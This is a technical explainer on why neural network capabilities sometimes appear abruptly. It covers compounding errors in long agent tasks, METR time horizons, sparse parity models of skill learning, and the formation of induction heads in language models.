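The curve's slope at any model size is minus a weighted average of the exponents, with each step weighted by its share of the remaining loss. As models grow, the slow-improving steps come to make up most of that loss, so the average exponent falls and the curve flattens. The curve's second derivative equals the variance of the exponents under those weights, so it is never negative.

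For example, suppose two steps each have a loss of 4. A tenfold increase in size divides one loss by 10 and the other by 1.8. The total falls from 8 to 2.62, a factor of 3. After another tenfold increase it falls to 1.27, a factor of only 2, because almost all the remaining loss comes from the step that improves more slowly. If the two exponents are equal, the line stays straight. Compounding can keep progress on the line or slow it down, but cannot speed it up.

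As an alternative, Hu and colleagues propose that a model contains multiple circuits, parts of the network that can each solve the task in a different way. (The section on copying repeated text describes circuits that researchers have found inside models.) Each circuit follows its own straight line, and the model succeeds as often as its best circuit does:

log(−log(success)) = min over i of (log k_i − a_i · log N)

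A curve that follows the lowest of several straight lines bends downwards where one line crosses below another. For instance, a circuit that improves slowly with model size might perform best in small models, until one that improves faster overtakes it in larger models. The idea comes from Varma and colleagues' explanation of how some networks first memorise their training examples and later learn the general rule.

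Hu and colleagues tested the hypothesis only by curve fitting. They blended two lines, giving more weight to the better one at each size, and the blend matched the measured curves more closely than a single line did. But two lines have twice as many free parameters as one, so a closer fit to six or seven points is unsurprising. Nobody looked for the two circuits inside the models, and the researchers call their own validation "superficial".

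A mixture of easy and hard questions could produce the same bend without any second circuit. Suppose all models solve one question in 20, and on each of the other 19 the loss halves with each step up in size, from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. The average success rate is then 5%, 7%, 18% and 40%. The −log of that average falls by 10%, then 36%, then 47%, even though the loss on each of the 19 questions falls by 50% every time. For these eight tasks, Hu and colleagues fitted only the average because they assumed that questions written to test one skill vary little in difficulty. Fitting a separate curve to each question, as they did for code, would test that assumption.

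On the code, film and date tasks, the evidence favours the view that the choice of metric produces the abrupt gains. Small models that score zero on an ordinary test have low but measurable success rates, which rise steadily with size. The forecasts also partly answer Wei's objection that nobody had shown how to predict exact match from small models, though only over a short distance. The tasks on which improvement accelerates remain unexplained. Neither coarse measurement nor multiplying success rates across steps can cause that acceleration, so either larger models solve the task differently or the mix of questions is uneven.

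### Compounding over long agent tasks

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running a command, and reading the results. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake, it completes n steps with probability p^n. Half of all runs finish a task of

n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

steps. That gives 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

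Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and asked for a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs.

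Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model erred later, so errors were not independent. Larger models showed this effect too, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not. When reasoning models had to add up a whole list in a single turn, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

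Even for reasoning models, p can depend on the length of the task. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of small calculations. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps were the start of a 48-step task. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The drop was larger for gpt-oss-20b when its task grew from 48 to 96 steps.

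Agents also repair some of their mistakes, which the formula doesn't allow for. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B agents recovered from 19% of their faulty steps and fully corrected 14% of the runs that contained errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs and found that the original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through and no response removed it. The sample leaves out successful runs, so it cannot show how often agents recover.

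The steps in a realistic task are hard to count, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. It then reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. If so, the length for 80% success should be 0.32 times the length for 50%. METR measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

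Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a more flexible curve suggested that the risk of failure falls during a task. Ruiqi Zhao shows that falling risk doesn't follow either. If tasks differ in difficulty, the average success curve can flatten as if risk were falling, even when the risk within every task is constant. The tasks do seem to differ. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

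The length of tasks that models can complete has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks of about a human working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than the lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), varying the treatment of human completion times changed doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3.

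Estimates of how long a task an agent can complete with high reliability are much less certain. If an agent succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks, a constant risk of failure implies 99% success on tasks of 35 minutes. The flexible curve, with the shape Ord reports for AI agents, implies 99% success only on tasks of about two minutes.

Compounding explains why small gains per step can greatly extend the tasks an agent completes, but a single fixed per-step success rate p does not describe real agents. Compounding alone also does not make their progress abrupt. With a constant risk of failure, success on tasks of a fixed length rises from 10% to 90% as the half-success length (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time) grows 21.9-fold, the same factor as in the arithmetic formula. If the half-success length doubles every 3.6 months, this rise takes about 16 months, whatever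 the task length.

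## Sparse parity, a jump that can be solved exactly

The arithmetic and code results don't show whether the skill behind a score improves steadily or in a burst. Researchers can answer that question for sparse parity, an artificial task simple enough to describe with an equation. Given a string of zeros and ones, a neural network must determine whether a few fixed positions contain an odd number of ones. The training data includes only strings and correct answers, so the network must also learn which positions matter.

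Parity is hard to learn piece by piece. Changing any one of the relevant bits changes the answer, so a network that uses only two of three relevant bits does no better than chance. With three relevant bits among 100, there are 161,700 possible sets of three positions, and only one of them predicts the answer.

### Many jumps, one smooth average

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, combined many such problems into one dataset. Each subtask has its own three relevant positions, and extra bits at the front of the string show which subtask applies. The frequencies follow a power law, so the kth most common subtask appears with probability

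p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

With their 500 subtasks and α = 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

They trained small networks with a single hidden layer, which is one row of units between the input and the output. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped along an S-shaped curve. The drops came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly. The results were similar when they compared networks with 10 to 500 hidden units, or training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. Networks went from failing a subtask to solving it at roughly a particular size, which depended on the subtask.

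Loss has no pass mark, so the scoring cannot have produced these jumps. The drops during training are a clear case of dynamics-driven abruptness.

To explain the smooth average, Michaud and colleagues make three assumptions. A network has either learned a skill or not, it learns common skills before rare ones, and the frequencies of the skills follow a power law. They call the skills "quanta", by analogy with the discrete packets of energy in physics. Suppose the loss is b on examples whose skill is missing and a on examples whose skill the network has learned. After n skills, the average loss is

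loss = a · (p_1 + … + p_n) + b · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The probabilities add up to 1, so this equals

loss = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of examples that still need a missing skill. Replacing the sum with an integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity gives n^(−α)/α, up to a constant, and therefore

loss − a ∝ n^(−α)

Each step in this process is a jump, but the total loss follows a power law. With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many skills reduces the removable loss to about 40% of its earlier value.

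Further assumptions turn the number of skills into a scaling law for each resource:

| Resource | Assumption | Skills learned | Removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | Every skill takes up the same number of parameters | n ∝ N | N^(−α) |
| Training examples, D | Every skill needs the same number of its own examples | n ∝ D^(1/(α+1)) | D^(−α/(α+1)) |
| Training steps, T | A skill half as common takes twice as long | n ∝ T^(1/(α+1)) | T^(−α/(α+1)) |

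The experiments produced power laws, but not exactly the predicted ones. For training steps with α = 0.4, the formula gives an exponent of 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. A subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, which was less than expected. With more training data, the number of subtasks learned grew roughly as predicted, but for small α the loss fell faster than predicted. The researchers suspect this happened because they recorded the loss at its lowest point, before the networks had learned some of the rarer subtasks.

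This account explains how jumps can add up to a smooth curve, but not why the jumps happen, because it assumes that a network learns each skill all at once.

### Why a product learns in a burst

Zhao writes that a useful toy model should predict a curve rather than merely offer an analogy. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, built one that does. They simplified the problem by supplying the skills ready-made. For each subtask k, their model contains a function g_k that gives the correct parity, written as +1 or −1, when that subtask applies, and 0 when it doesn't. The model's output is

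output = a_1·b_1·g_1 + a_2·b_2·g_2 + …

The correct output is S·g_k, where S is a fixed size. Training only has to raise each product a_k·b_k, called the skill strength R, from near zero to S.

Each skill has two adjustable numbers because a signal in a neural network passes through several layers, and each layer multiplies it by a weight. Here a stands for a weight in one layer and b for a weight in another.

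The loss on a skill is (S − R)²/2, weighted by the skill's frequency p. With learning rate η, which sets the size of the training steps, gradient descent changes the two weights at the rates

da/dt = η·p·b·(S − R)

db/dt = η·p·a·(S − R)

Each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight. Since R = ab, the product rule gives

dR/dt = η·p·(a² + b²)·(S − R)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and a² + b² = 2R. So

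dR/dt = 2·η·p·R·(S − R)

Learning is slow at first because R is small, and slow at the end because S − R is small. It is fastest halfway, when R = S/2. The solution, starting from strength R₀, is the S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

R/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) · exp(−2·η·p·S·t))

Nam and colleagues credit this equation to earlier work by Saxe and colleagues on networks that contain only multiplications and additions.

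For comparison, suppose each skill had a single weight w instead of a product. Then R = w, and

dR/dt = η·p·(S − R)

R/S = 1 − exp(−η·p·t)

This curve has no plateau. It rises fastest at the first step and slows from then on. The two models have the same skills, frequencies and loss, so the plateau must come from multiplying weights together.

Nam and colleagues show in an appendix that the one-weight model produces the same power laws for the average loss, so we can't tell from those laws whether the skills jump.

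The sigmoid also shows what makes a jump late and what makes it sharp. Skill strength reaches its midpoint at

t = ln(S/R₀ − 1) / (2·η·p·S)

and takes 4.4/(2·η·p·S) to rise from 10% to 90%. Halving a skill's frequency doubles both times. The starting strength affects only the wait. If R₀ is 1% of S, the midpoint comes at 4.6 in units of 1/(2·η·p·S). If R₀ is 0.01% of S, it comes at 9.2, but the rise still takes 4.4. The weaker the skill is at the start, the more sudden its arrival looks compared with the time before it.

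Learning continues during the plateau. While R is small, it grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises almost linearly from the first step. In this model, someone who could measure very small skill strengths could forecast the jump long before it happened.

### The same jump under exact match

One worked example can combine both explanations of abrupt gains. We measure time in units of 1/(2·η·p·S) and start from R = 0.01S. We then treat R/S as the probability of getting each token right and apply the compounding formula from the arithmetic section to five tokens that must all be right.

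| Time | R/S | Exact match on 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.000002 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.98 |

Exact-match scoring delays and sharpens a jump that is already present in the skill itself. Skill strength passes its midpoint at time 4.6, while exact match passes its midpoint at 6.5. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 units of time for skill strength and 3.3 for exact match. At time 4, the model has more than a third of the skill but still fails over 99% of the questions.

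As the answer gets longer, the rise keeps moving later but soon stops getting much sharper. For a 50-token answer, the midpoint moves to 8.9 and the rise takes 3.1. The rise never takes less than about 3.08, however long the answer.

The one-weight model shows how much of a jump scoring can create by itself. For each curve, the next table gives the time to reach 90% divided by the time to reach 10%. A smaller ratio means a more sudden rise.

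| | Skill strength | Exact match on 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per skill | 22 | 3.9 |
| Product of two weights, starting at 0.01S | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Exact match makes even the steady learner look fairly abrupt. Someone who saw only a curve with a ratio of 3 or 4 could not tell whether the learning or the scoring had produced it, but a plot of skill strength would settle the question. (Longer answers steepen the curve here, unlike in the arithmetic section, because the remaining error on each token shrinks exponentially late in training instead of following a power law.)

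### Predicting five skills from one

A real network has no ready-made skill functions, so it needs extra time, examples and hidden units to find the relevant bits. Nam and colleagues therefore added one constant for each of these three resources. They fitted each constant to a two-layer network trained on one parity skill, then used it to predict the curves of a network trained on five. The kth skill's frequency was proportional to k^(−1.6), and each skill depended on three of 32 bits.

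The constant slows the sigmoid by a factor of 22 over training time. Nothing else changes, so a skill's frequency alone determines when it appears. The fifth skill is about 13 times rarer than the first, so it should take about 13 times as long to appear.

Over the amount of data, the ready-made model needs only one example of a skill to learn it, given enough training. The extended version needs 800. If the training set holds d examples of a skill and d is less than 800, the final strength is

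R = S · (1 − √(1 − d/800))

A skill reaches 29% of its full strength after 400 examples of that skill, half after 600, and full strength after 800. Reaching full strength takes about 1,350 training examples in total for the most common of the five skills and about 17,700 for the rarest.

Each skill needs four hidden units, and as network size increases, the units go to the most common skills first. A network with ten units should therefore learn the two most common skills fully, the third at half strength, and the other two not at all.

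These predictions matched the overall pattern in the five-skill networks well, but the errors differed by resource. As training time increased, the skills began to appear at about the predicted times but took longer to reach full strength, because the network builds each skill from several units that learn at different speeds. As the amount of data increased, skill strength jumped more sharply than predicted. The formula predicts partial strength from a few dozen examples, but the networks learned almost nothing from so few. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a few rare examples as noise among the common ones.

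The results varied most from run to run when network size was the quantity being changed. In ten runs with ten hidden units, the most common skill always reached 98% of its full strength. One run failed to learn the second skill, and another skipped the third and partly learned the fourth instead. In the nine runs that learned the third skill, it reached 52% to 92% of full strength, above the predicted 50%. Starting weights can thus determine which of the less common skills a small network learns.

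The jumps over training time, data and size do not all have the same cause. Only the jump over training time needs the product of weights. With similar extensions, the one-weight model produces the same jumps over data and size, where a skill appears once the network has seen enough examples or has enough units. The S-shaped learning curve therefore cannot explain every jump between small and large models. If small models lack the capacity for a skill, they will never learn it, however long they train.

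Nam and colleagues also trained a small transformer on five parity skills, this time with frequencies proportional to k^(−1.9). They recorded when each skill reached 5% of its full strength. These times, averaged over five runs, grew in proportion to k^1.9, as the sigmoid predicts. This test covers only when the skills start to appear. The researchers did not test whether the transformer's skills also jump as data or model size increases.

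### Where the skills come from

The solvable model leaves out the hardest part of learning parity, which is discovering which bits matter. Nam and colleagues replace that search with a constant. Because the constant fits, they speculate that the search itself follows similar dynamics, but they leave the proof to future work.

Researchers also put the power law into the parity data by hand, and for natural text it is only a hypothesis. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, proposes a reason it might hold. Brill models all possible inputs as points on a grid and links two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right answer for both. Each cluster of linked points is then a subtask. If the links are random, the sizes of the clusters depend on how common links are. At one critical density of links, the sizes follow a power law, and in a grid with many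 dimensions this gives α = 1.

That value would make the loss fall much faster than it does in language models, where measured exponents for parameters are around 0.08. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Brill uses effective degrees of freedom and leaves open how these relate to parameters. The theory also covers data with no separate skills. Above the critical density, one giant cluster dominates, and a network improves by fitting a single complicated function more precisely. Brill's theory may therefore explain where discrete skills come from, but it also includes conditions under which learning is better described as smooth.

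### When skills interact

In both the 2023 and 2024 models, every example uses exactly one skill, and learning one skill has no effect on the others. Later work has dropped each of these assumptions.

Skills can compete during training even if they have nothing in common. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a two-layer network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The sigmoid implies that the rare task should take ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and the network's performance on it began to improve rapidly just as the network finished learning the common task. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

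They trace it to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The derivation above uses plain gradient descent, where a small gradient produces a small change. In a simplified model of two skills trained this way, the delay grew roughly in proportion to the rarity of the second skill. But researchers often train networks with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the steps. In the extreme version of this rescaling, every weight moves by the same amount, and only the sign of its gradient matters. While the common skill is still improving, its larger gradient determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned that skill, its gradient vanishes, and the rare skill's gradient determines the signs of steps that are still full size. With this extreme version, the second skill took about twice as long as the first, no matter how rare it was. Adam's results fell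 between those of plain gradient descent and the extreme version.

Michaud and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, which may be why the networks learned rare subtasks earlier than the theory predicted. Nam and colleagues used plain gradient descent for their timing experiments. The sigmoid therefore describes one skill well under one kind of training, but its link between how often a skill appears in the data and when it is learned does not hold for every optimizer.

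Skills can also build on each other, but the subtasks in the 2023 task and model are independent. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) names this as one of the main limitations and introduces a version in which an example can activate two subtasks at once. The network must then report the parity of both sets of bits together, so two three-bit subtasks become a single six-bit problem.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) studied both separate and combined skills. They first reproduced the basic result with 64 separate parity tasks. The loss on each task fell abruptly, and the transition in the average loss was 22.6 times broader than that of the median task. More frequent tasks were generally learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

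They then built 32 tasks that each combine two parities, one private to the task and one shared by all 32. The combining rule, called NAND, gives 0 if both parities are 1 and 1 otherwise. On one task they highlight, the loss first dropped to about half a bit and stayed there, then collapsed when the network learned the shared parity.

The half-bit plateau follows from the rule. If the private parity is 0, the answer is 1 regardless of the shared parity. If the private parity is 1, the answer depends on the shared parity, and a network that has not learned it can only guess, which gives a loss of one bit. Each case occurs half the time, so the average loss is half a bit. A skill made of several parts can therefore improve in steps, and with enough small steps the curve would look smooth.

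Task frequency can also change the order of learning. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on simple parities together with tasks that build on them. When the composite tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as the simple ones, the networks learned the simple ones first. When they appeared five times as often, the networks learned most of the composite tasks first, apparently without using the simpler skill. The researchers propose that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by its frequency. That rule is more realistic than one based on frequency alone, but it is harder to make forecasts with, because a skill's difficulty changes as the network learns others.

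### Single-scale and multi-scale tokens

To find out whether language models behave like the parity networks, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. For the six smaller models, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit the trend, and the researchers left it out of the estimate.

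If each token depended on one skill, its loss should stay high up to some model size and then drop. Some tokens, called single-scale tokens, followed this pattern. Much more often, the loss improved at several sizes, and the researchers explain these multi-scale tokens by assuming that several skills help to predict them. They also note that, unlike parity losses, token losses do not fall into solved and unsolved groups.

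This result weakly supports the theory. A multi-scale token could depend on many discrete skills that models learn at different sizes, or on one ability that improves steadily, and both would produce similar curves. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to assume that most tokens depend on many hidden jumps. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

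Even the single-scale tokens may not show real jumps. The researchers had only one training run for each model size, so a sudden drop could reflect chance differences between runs. They suggest repeating each size with several seeds. If the average over seeds fell smoothly, the apparent jump would be noise. Baherwani and colleagues found variation between Pythia runs, which makes this concern more serious.

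Michaud and colleagues also looked for the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and computed how a training step on each token would change the model's weights. They grouped tokens that would change the weights in similar ways, assuming that these tokens use the same part of the network. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing numbers that continued a sequence.

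If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The researchers measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But when they applied the same method to a parity network whose true exponent was known to be −1.4, it gave about −1.1. That error of 0.3 is larger than the 0.16 gap between the predicted and measured exponents for Pythia, so their rough agreement is weak evidence for the theory. The grouping also assumes that each token uses one skill, which conflicts with the finding that most tokens improve at several model sizes.

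### What parity can establish

Sparse parity shows that gradient descent can produce a jump that isn't caused by the metric, and that hundreds of such jumps can add up to a smooth average loss. The solvable model also explains how jumps over training time can arise, because multiplying weights together is enough to create a plateau followed by rapid improvement. Language models multiply weights across many layers.

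We can't tell from sparse parity how many skills in a language model are learned in a jump. The researchers chose parity because a network gains nothing from part of the solution, whereas a half-learned rule of grammar or a rough sense of a topic makes the next word easier to predict. They also knew every skill and its frequency in advance. In a language model, researchers first have to identify a skill, then follow it through a single training run to check whether the loss on the tokens that need it drops when its mechanism forms.

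## Copying repeated text

To find a jump in a language model like those in the parity networks, researchers need a skill whose mechanism they can watch as it forms. The best-studied example is copying. When a phrase begins to repeat in a passage, a language model can usually predict the rest of it, even if the phrase is a random string that never appeared in training.

### How two attention heads copy

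Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this ability to pairs of attention heads in different layers. One of their examples is the opening of Harry Potter, where the name "Dursleys" takes up three tokens, "D", "urs" and "leys". When the name comes up again and the model has just read "urs", it can find the next token in three steps:

1. At the first "leys", a head in a lower layer has already attended to the token before it and stored a mark there, recording that the previous token was "urs". This is a previous-token head.
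2. At the second "urs", a head in a higher layer compares the current token with these marks and finds a match at the first "leys".
3. The same head copies the token at that position, which makes "leys" more probable as the next token. This is an induction head.

Induction heads compare tokens instead of looking up memorised phrases, so they work for any pair of tokens. Researchers therefore test for them by giving the model a random sequence twice. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention, during the repeat, that goes to the token that followed the current one the first time, and a perfect induction head scores 1. A standard model with one layer cannot form an induction head, because a head in an earlier layer must first mark each token with the one before it.

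### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. To measure how much a model benefits from context, they calculated how much lower its loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference grew to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. With a difference of 0.4 nats, the typical probability of the correct token is 1.5 times as high at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period. In the one-layer model, the difference did not grow in this way and no induction heads formed.

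The ordinary training loss also had a bump at this point, where it fell visibly faster than before or after. The choice of scoring method cannot explain this bump. The change was also large enough to show in an average over all text, where a jump in arithmetic would be invisible. Some predictions got worse during the jump. The passage mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before it first mentions "Mrs Potter", and the loss on "Potter" rose, as expected if the model had begun to copy whatever had followed "Mrs" earlier.

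That two things happen at the same time does not prove that one causes the other, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and attends most where they match. The researchers replaced each key with a blend of two:

new key at position j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. The blend gives every position information about the token before it, as a previous-token head does. With this change, one-layer models also showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier.

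The researchers also removed induction heads from small, fully trained attention-only models, and almost all the benefit of context disappeared, which shows that the finished models rely on these heads. The change of architecture is better evidence about the jump itself, because it changed when the jump happened. The evidence is weaker for large models, because the researchers had no removal experiments and only about 15 checkpoints per run. They also note that models might learn at this stage to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

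### Why the parts arrive in a burst

Copying requires both the marks and a head that looks for matching ones, and neither helps without the other. The training signal for each part is therefore proportional to the strength of the other, as in the product model of sparse parity. If the benefit is the product of the two strengths and both are 0.01, raising one by 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the benefit. Once the other has reached 0.5, the same increase adds 0.005, fifty times as much.

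*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) directly tests this explanation. The researchers trained two-layer models on sequences such as A 0 B 1 A, where the right answer is 0, the label that followed A earlier. In some runs they held parts of the circuit at their ideal values from the start, so that the model had to learn only the rest.

| Parts supplied from the start | Parts left to learn | How the loss fell |
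|---|---|---|
| None | Marking, matching and copying | Plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| Marking | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a sharper fall over about 75,000 |
| Copying | Marking and matching | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 |
| Marking and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Marking and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential, with no plateau |

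Each part improves more or less smoothly when the model already has the others, but the plateau returns when the model has to learn two or more together. Adding more kinds of item slowed the matching, adding more labels slowed the copying, and either change delayed the whole jump.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduced the mechanism further, using a simplified transformer in which only 19 numbers can change during training. Three of them make up the induction circuit, and training those three alone gave almost the same loss curve as training all 19. They proved that the three grow in a fixed order and that the time to the jump grows with the square of the context length. These are small artificial models, but they show that gradient descent can produce the plateau and the fall in loss from this circuit alone.

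### Sudden success on single prompts

Baherwani and colleagues looked for jumps in ordinary language models, using the Pythia runs with ten seeds at each size. In their main test, the prompt contains the numbers 1 to 9 in order, then repeats them up to 8. The model passes if 9 is the most probable next token. All ten runs at both 160 million and 410 million parameters passed by the end of training, but some smaller ones did not. As in the pattern described earlier, the probability of the correct token rose steeply, at times that varied widely between seeds but came sooner on average in larger models.

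Three further tests gave similar results. The model had to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out that if Mary and John go shopping and John gives someone a drink, that person is Mary.

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that passed with the one before it. They ran the later model on the prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern. Then they ran the earlier model on the same prompt and patched one head at a time, forcing it to use the later model's pattern. They ranked the heads by how much each patch raised the probability of the correct token, then patched up to 16 of the highest-ranked heads together.

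The patches recovered most of the gain, although the rest of the earlier model was unchanged. Patching more heads had a larger effect, and in the copying test both a previous-token head and a copying head were necessary. So the earlier model could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right places. This is strong evidence that the attention patterns were what the earlier model lacked. It doesn't show that they were the only thing that was hard to learn, because everything else may have developed during the preceding plateau. The researchers also chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, so some gain was guaranteed.

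### Supplying the right pattern

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built two tasks that each have one. In the first, an extension of sparse parity, the model reads 16 random bits and writes 16 more, each the parity of three input bits at fixed positions. The loss on each output bit stayed flat and then dropped abruptly. In one drop they examined, two attention heads switched at the same time from attending roughly uniformly to focusing on the relevant bits.

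The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct bits. With the bonus, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once, with no plateau. When each output depended on eight bits, a model without the bonus made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with the bonus finished in under 1,000. Nearly all of the delay here therefore comes from searching for the relevant bits, a step the solvable parity model left out, and computing their parity afterwards is easy.

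The other task uses rows of coloured cells. One of many rules determines each new cell from three neighbouring cells in the row above, and the model must infer the rule from earlier rows. The correct pattern is always the same small window, but longer rows made it harder to find and lengthened the plateau. With 512 cells per row, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. With the bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every row length.

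These experiments also suggest why larger models tend to learn such skills sooner. Adding attention heads consistently lowered the final loss on both tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues think that each head searches separately for a useful pattern. Similarly, models in the clamping study with a single head in the second layer still learned the task, but more slowly. Both synthetic tasks differ from copying because the right places depend only on position, whereas an induction head has to find them by content.

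### A component that forms first

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measures copying over many random sequences instead of single prompts. Its measure, copy advantage, is the gain in log probability when a sequence repeats. Howe tested five sets of public Pythia checkpoints, from models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. At step 512, after 1.07 billion training tokens, the copy advantage was 0.022 nats and the best prefix-matching score was 0.019. By the next checkpoint tested, after 2.1 billion tokens, they had risen to 9.7 nats and 0.93. A gain of 9.7 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 16,000.

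The previous-token head was partly formed before the leap, with a score of 0.37, about ten times its starting level. Howe found the same order in two generations of OLMo, an open model family from the research institute AI2. After 8 billion tokens, the first OLMo had a clear previous-token head but a copy advantage of only 0.71 nats. After 1 billion tokens, OLMo 2 had a weaker previous-token head and no copy advantage.

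A previous-token head can form early because knowing the previous token can help a model even without the other part, for example when the next word depends on the last two. Howe's experiments with synthetic languages support this explanation. In a language without repetition, where each token depended only on the one before it, a previous-token head formed in none of ten runs. In another, where two preceding tokens mattered, one formed in all ten runs in which Howe prevented copying from developing. The remaining parts still depend on each other, and the clamping experiments show that they produce a jump even when the marks are there from the start.

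A component that forms earlier also makes the jump predictable. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different seeds. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier. Runs that crossed the threshold sooner also tended to learn to copy sooner, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The training loss predicted this order equally well, but only a median of 50 steps ahead.

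Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the warning time. Across 80 runs, the warning typically came about 84% of the way to the jump, and a forecast based on that proportion was right for all five runs in a blind test. But a previous-token head that forms for other reasons gives a false alarm, so in the language where two tokens mattered, Howe had to combine this warning with an early sign of copying.

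### Configuration, seed or prompt

All five Pythia models jumped in the same interval, and Howe attributes this to their shared batch size and context length. That explanation comes from work by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with many combinations of settings and fitted a formula for when induction heads begin to form:

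steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23%, although the model then trains on 55% more text before the jump. The formula's predictions, converted to tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, and model size made no significant difference. For Pythia's settings, 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula puts the jump at about step 390. That is somewhat early, since Howe found no induction heads at step 512, but close for a formula that covers such a wide range of settings.

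The formula also implies that with longer contexts the jump comes after fewer training steps, whereas Muşat and colleagues found that longer contexts delay it. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict between their results and another study's. In ordinary text, a longer context makes the search harder, but it also gives the model more tokens and more repeated phrases per step, and in their experiments the second effect was larger.

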